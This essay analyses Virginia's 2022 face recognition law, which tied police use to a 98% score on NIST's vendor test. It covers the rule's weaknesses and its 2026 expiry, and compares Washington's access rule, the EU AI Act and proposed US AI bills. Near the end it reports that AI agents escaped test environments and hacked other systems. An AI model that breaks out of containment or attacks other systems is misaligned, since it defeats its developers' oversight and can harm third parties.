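In five years Virginia banned local police from using face recognition, then allowed it if the software met a minimum score on NIST's test, and then let the ban return. Virginia has the fullest record of any state of what happens when a law cites a vendor test.

Virginia's ban on local police use of face recognition began with an investigation by *The Virginian-Pilot*, which found that gang detectives in Norfolk were using Clearview AI's app without city leaders' knowledge. Lashrecse Aird, a Democratic delegate, drafted a bill in response, and no lawmaker voted against it, according to PW Perspective's *Virginia lawmakers ban police use of facial recognition*. From July 1, 2021, local and campus police couldn't buy or use face recognition unless a statute expressly allowed it, and any such statute had to give the police force exclusive control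 of the system. The privacy group EPIC noted in *Virginia to Ban Local Police from Using Facial Recognition* (2021) that this condition would exclude Clearview, whose customers search a photo collection that the company keeps.

The ban didn't cover the State Police, who could still compare a suspect's picture with a database of mugshots.

Face recognition companies had little say in 2021. Their lobbyists came prepared the following year, state senator Scott Surovell told Reuters (Carrier Management, 2022). Clearview hired six lobbyists, according to ID Tech Wire. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2022) urged the governor to sign the new bill, arguing that it would help police solve cold cases and fight human trafficking. Several murders in Northern Virginia, including those attributed to a man the press called the "shopping cart killer", also influenced the debate.

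Opponents pointed to Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested after face recognition software wrongly linked his driver's license photo to grainy footage of a theft. Marcia Price, a Democratic delegate, asked, "Why should we allow law enforcement to use it?" (Insurance Journal, 2022). The bill passed the 100-member House of Delegates with 54 votes and the 40-member Senate with 27, and became law on April 27, 2022.

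The new law replaced the requirement of exclusive control, which Clearview couldn't meet, with an accuracy requirement that it could. Clearview had entered NIST's test the year before. Companies that lobby for a rule based on a public test usually know their own scores, though that doesn't make the accuracy requirement a bad one.

### What the 2022 statute required

Police could use only technology that the state's purchasing office, the Division of Purchases and Supply, had approved. The Code of Virginia's *Facial recognition technology; authorized uses* set these conditions for approval and continued use:

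- NIST had evaluated the technology as part of the "Face Recognition Vendor Test".
- The algorithm had scored at least 98% true positives, meaning correct matches of the same person, on "one or more datasets relevant to the application" in an FRVT report.
- The algorithm showed "minimal performance variations" across race, skin tone, ethnicity and gender.
- The vendor supplied assessments and benchmarks from NIST every year to confirm that it still complied.

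The statute also limited what police could do with an approved system. It listed 14 permitted purposes, such as identifying a suspect, a crime victim or a missing person, and prohibited police from tracking people in public in real time. An officer couldn't cite a match in an affidavit for a warrant, but a defendant could use one as evidence of innocence. Operators who broke the rules committed a misdemeanor.

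Purchasing officials had to turn these conditions into a list of approved algorithms. The directive that the Virginia Department of General Services sent to police chiefs and sheriffs in June 2025 was stricter than the statute. Every approved algorithm had reached 98% on at least five datasets in NIST's 1:1 test or on at least three in its 1:N test. Officials could do this without new legislation because the statute set only a minimum.

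The directive also excluded companies, regardless of their scores, if the state's information security policy barred them from contracts. A police force that wanted to use an algorithm that was not on the list could ask for a review.

Approved companies ranged from IDEMIA and Clearview to developers that few police chiefs would have heard of. The list included both corsight-000, the first library Corsight AI sent to NIST, and the later corsight-003. One entry, "much_004" from Mukh Technologies, isn't in NIST's format, which would make it harder for a police force to look up.

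### Where the rule was weak

A true positive rate means little without an FMR, because lowering the threshold raises both. Neither the statute nor the directive specified an FMR. But for the 1:1 test, the directive's heading indicates that officials used NIST's summary table, in which NIST has fixed an FMR for each photo set, so they in effect adopted NIST's choices. They didn't require police to run the software at the same threshold, so a force could set a looser one and still be using an approved algorithm.

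For the 1:N test, the heading refers to results with "R=1, T=0", NIST's notation for counting a search as successful if the right person comes first in the candidate list, however low the score. The measure suits detectives who check candidates by eye, but it leaves out searches for people who aren't in the database. An algorithm could find 98% of the people who are in the database and still put a stranger at the top of the list in every search for someone who isn't.

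That kind of error led to the arrest of Robert Williams, and Virginia's 98% didn't measure it. The ban on citing a match in an affidavit might not have prevented his arrest either. Detroit police had put his picture in a photo lineup, and a security contractor who had seen only the video picked him out. A Virginia officer could have cited the lineup in the affidavit without mentioning the software.

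Critics of the bill sometimes misread the number too. In *Virginia's Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway* (2022), Gilligan warned that even a 98% requirement could lead to many misidentifications, and calculated that a 0.1% error rate in Florida would wrongly expose eight people a month to investigation. The conclusion is reasonable, but the remaining 2% are people the software failed to recognize. The share of innocent people it wrongly picks out could be much higher or lower.

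The directive mostly fixed the provision that let an algorithm qualify on one dataset. Under the statute, each photo set NIST added gave a vendor another chance to pass. Requiring five sets removed most of that advantage. But NIST's 1:1 table had seven sets at about that time, so an algorithm could do badly on two, such as those with side views, and still qualify.

Letting vendors qualify on 1:1 results alone was a bigger mistake. A detective with a picture of an unknown suspect needs a one-to-many search, which NIST tests separately.

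Neither document defined "minimal" variation. In NIST's 2019 study, false matches varied far more between groups than misses did, so an official could call the variation minimal for most algorithms by comparing misses, or reject many of them by comparing false matches. The *2026 Legislative Update* (2026), which the Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council wrote to train prosecutors and police, describes a clearer rule of at least 98% true positives "across all demographic groups", but the enacted text doesn't contain that rule.

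Virginia's yearly proof was weaker than it looks, because a vendor with an old algorithm could have sent the state the same figures each year. A compiled library doesn't change, so it gets the same score on the same photographs every year, and NIST doesn't normally run a company's older algorithms on new photographs.

Then NIST changed the name of the test. Slides from 2023 on the website of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, describe the name FRVT as "being phased out". NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality* reports that NIST replaced the name that August in the technical documents for one of its tests. Read literally, the statute could not have covered an algorithm that NIST first tested in 2024, because no test had the required name by then. Virginia's officials sensibly ignored the problem, and the 2025 directive still used the old name. The change did no harm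 because NIST had kept its procedures the same. If NIST had also changed what it measured, the 98% would have applied to a different quantity without a vote in Virginia.

NIST had no part in the arrangement. It declined to comment on the bill, citing its practice of not discussing legislation.

### The case for the law

The industry's main defense is that the alternative was worse. In *Virginia's New Rules for Facial Recognition and What They Mean* (2022), the Security Industry Association, which lobbies for manufacturers, wrote that NIST's test had become the world standard for independent comparison. It conceded that NIST hadn't set up the program to certify an accuracy standard. But no state legislature could build a test with 12 million people in the database, and Virginia could use NIST's for free. The requirement also excluded products NIST had never tested, such as Amazon's Rekognition,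 regardless of their makers' accuracy claims.

Surovell, who sponsored the bill, stressed that it covered the State Police, whose use of the technology was otherwise "wide open, except for the Constitution". That was the supporters' best argument, because the 2021 ban had not restricted the State Police.

The ACLU of Virginia's *Oppose Expanding the Surveillance State* (2022), a letter it wrote with five other groups, objected that NIST's databases were much smaller than those police search, and that NIST hadn't measured demographic differences on surveillance images. The Security Industry Association replied that NIST's databases were at least as large as any the police would have. The association is right about mugshot searches, since few police files hold as many people as NIST's 12 million, but the ACLU is right about Clearview, whose customers search billions of photographs. Virginia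 approved clearviewai-001 based on tests with databases perhaps a thousandth that size.

Os Keyes, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Reuters that checking the algorithm was like trying to stop police brutality by "checking the gun isn't racist". Keyes thought the check was better than nothing, but said the real problem was the person holding the gun. The argument fits the Williams case, in which officers treated a weak lead as a strong one. Aird, who had written the ban, said of its replacement, "it's progress, but I don't know."

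### Four years without evidence

The 2022 act required the Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services to study how police used face recognition and to recommend improvements, particularly on race and gender, by November 2025. No police force had reported using the technology in 2023 or 2024, so the department had nothing to study and made no recommendations.

It then surveyed 199 police departments to find out why, and analyzed 154 replies. Three departments said they had used the technology. Two hadn't reported it because the law allowed them not to while their investigations continued, and the third didn't know it had to report. Of the other 151 departments, 132 had never considered using it. Lack of money was the most common reason, given by 67 departments, and 57 had no particular reason. Only eight mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting rules. One of those blamed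 "unknown moves by the legislature" for its reluctance to spend tax money.

The 98% rule therefore probably didn't put many departments off. The survey can't show whether the rule protected anyone, because hardly any department used an approved system. At a hearing in February 2022, a retired police major testified that officers in Northern Virginia had used the technology in thousands of cases before the ban, with no misidentifications. The drop to almost none is large, and departments may have used the technology without reporting it. One said in the survey that it had access through partner agencies if it needed it.

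The 2022 act and its accuracy rule expired on July 1, 2026, a date the legislature had written into the act. An expiry date makes lawmakers reconsider a rule, but the study that should have informed them was empty. The Code of Virginia again contains the 2021 ban for local and campus police. That ban never applied to the State Police, so without the 2022 act they have neither a ban nor a minimum score, which is the situation Surovell had criticized.

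### Washington's access rule

Washington State passed a law on government use of face recognition in March 2020, with Microsoft's public support, and it took effect in July 2021. An agency that deploys a face recognition service must require the provider to offer a technical connection through which outsiders can run "legitimate, independent, and reasonable tests" of its accuracy and of unfair differences between groups. The law doesn't name a test or set a minimum score, but if a test finds material unfair differences, the provider has 90 days to develop and carry out a plan to reduce them. Agencies that use the technology for decisions with serious consequences, such as denying somebody a job or a loan, must first test it under operational conditions.

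This approach avoids several of Virginia's problems. Nobody has to amend the law when NIST renames a program, and outsiders can test the service customers use instead of a library the vendor prepared for a laboratory. Amazon's objection that Rekognition couldn't run outside its cloud also no longer applies, because the testing happens in that cloud.

Washington's law doesn't appoint or pay a tester. Outside researchers need thousands of correctly named photographs, which they mostly don't have, and a provider can argue that a particular test isn't "reasonable". An agency's own test is likely to be small. If a sheriff's office searched for 50 people it knew were in the database and found 49, it would measure 98%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 89% to nearly 100%. Washington's term "material" is also as vague as Virginia's "minimal". Still, Washington's law lets a capable tester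 examine the product, while Virginia's relied on a better tester that had no way to check the product police would use.

### The choices in AI law

As of December 2026, European Union law lets a public body test AI models, and the US Congress has three major proposals for a similar law.

| Law or proposal | Fixes a score? | Names a test? | Empowers a tester? |
|---|---|---|---|
| USA PATRIOT Act, 2001 | No | No | Yes, NIST |
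| Virginia, 2022 (expired) | Yes, 98% true positives | Yes, FRVT | No |
| Washington State, 2020 | No | No | Partly: outsiders get access, but no one has a duty to use it |
| EU AI Act | No | No | Yes, the European Commission |
| FRONTIER Act (proposal) | None reported | None reported | Yes, a new regulator |
| MONITOR Act (proposal) | None reported | None reported | Yes, a new regulator that must approve releases |
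| SAFE AI Act (draft) | None reported | None reported | Yes, with evaluators inside companies |

The AI Act doesn't set a passing score for models. It uses its best-known number to identify which models face the strictest duties. As enacted in 2024, the Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ computing operations. Lawmakers expected the figure to become outdated and let the Commission change it without a new act. Virginia's purchasing office could raise the state's threshold, but it had no power to correct a number that turned out to measure the wrong thing.

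Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models itself, restrict their sale and fine their providers, The Next Web reported that month in "The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...". A panel of independent scientists can also alert it to a risk. Virginia had to take the vendor's word for which version the police were running, while the Commission can check for itself. But vendors could tell from Virginia's rule whether they qualified, whereas providers in Europe can't look up which result would lead the Commission to restrict their models.

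The Commission may soon use these powers. After Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems, it planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as December, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Reuters (December 2026). Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, The Next Web reported in October. If they are right, the Commission can examine a model on the market but not an accident that happened during its developer's testing.

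All three American proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, according to Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act wouldn't set binding federal safety standards. This avoids fixing a number that would become outdated, but the regulator would still need a reason to block a model. Virginia's officials had to apply the word "minimal" for years and never published how they interpreted it. A regulator given only the word "dangerous" could do the same, and a blocked developer would find the decision hard to predict or challenge. Congress could prevent this by requiring the regulator to publish its criteria before it blocks any model.

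Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, so somebody would have to decide what passes. Virginia's experience favors leaving that to the regulator. The legislature required only one dataset, and officials who had to work with NIST's tables raised the requirement to five or three. However, they also accepted 1:1 results in place of search results, and nobody outside the office had a formal chance to object. Public comment on the standard would be a simple safeguard. Requiring approval before release could also create a queue, as with encryption certificates, but this one would delay every customer, not just federal agencies.

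The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Evaluators who can see which version a company is about to release wouldn't have to rely on the company to tell them. The draft would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Liability would still work if the tests turned out to be poor, because a court can look at the damage instead of a test score. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months, and developers will probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

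The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. To enforce a limit, the government would need a measure precise enough to detect the growth. The top of the range around METR's February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 16 times the bottom. If the limit were a doubling in a year, a regulator using that measure often couldn't tell whether a company had broken it.

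None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, so a state could still write its own rule that relies on federal tests, as Virginia did. A 2024 statute requiring evaluation by the "US AI Safety Institute" would already be out of date, because the institute has been renamed twice. Adding "or its successor" would solve that, but it wouldn't help if the tester stopped publishing. A state whose rule depended on the institute's public reports would have had no new ones on American models since June 2026.
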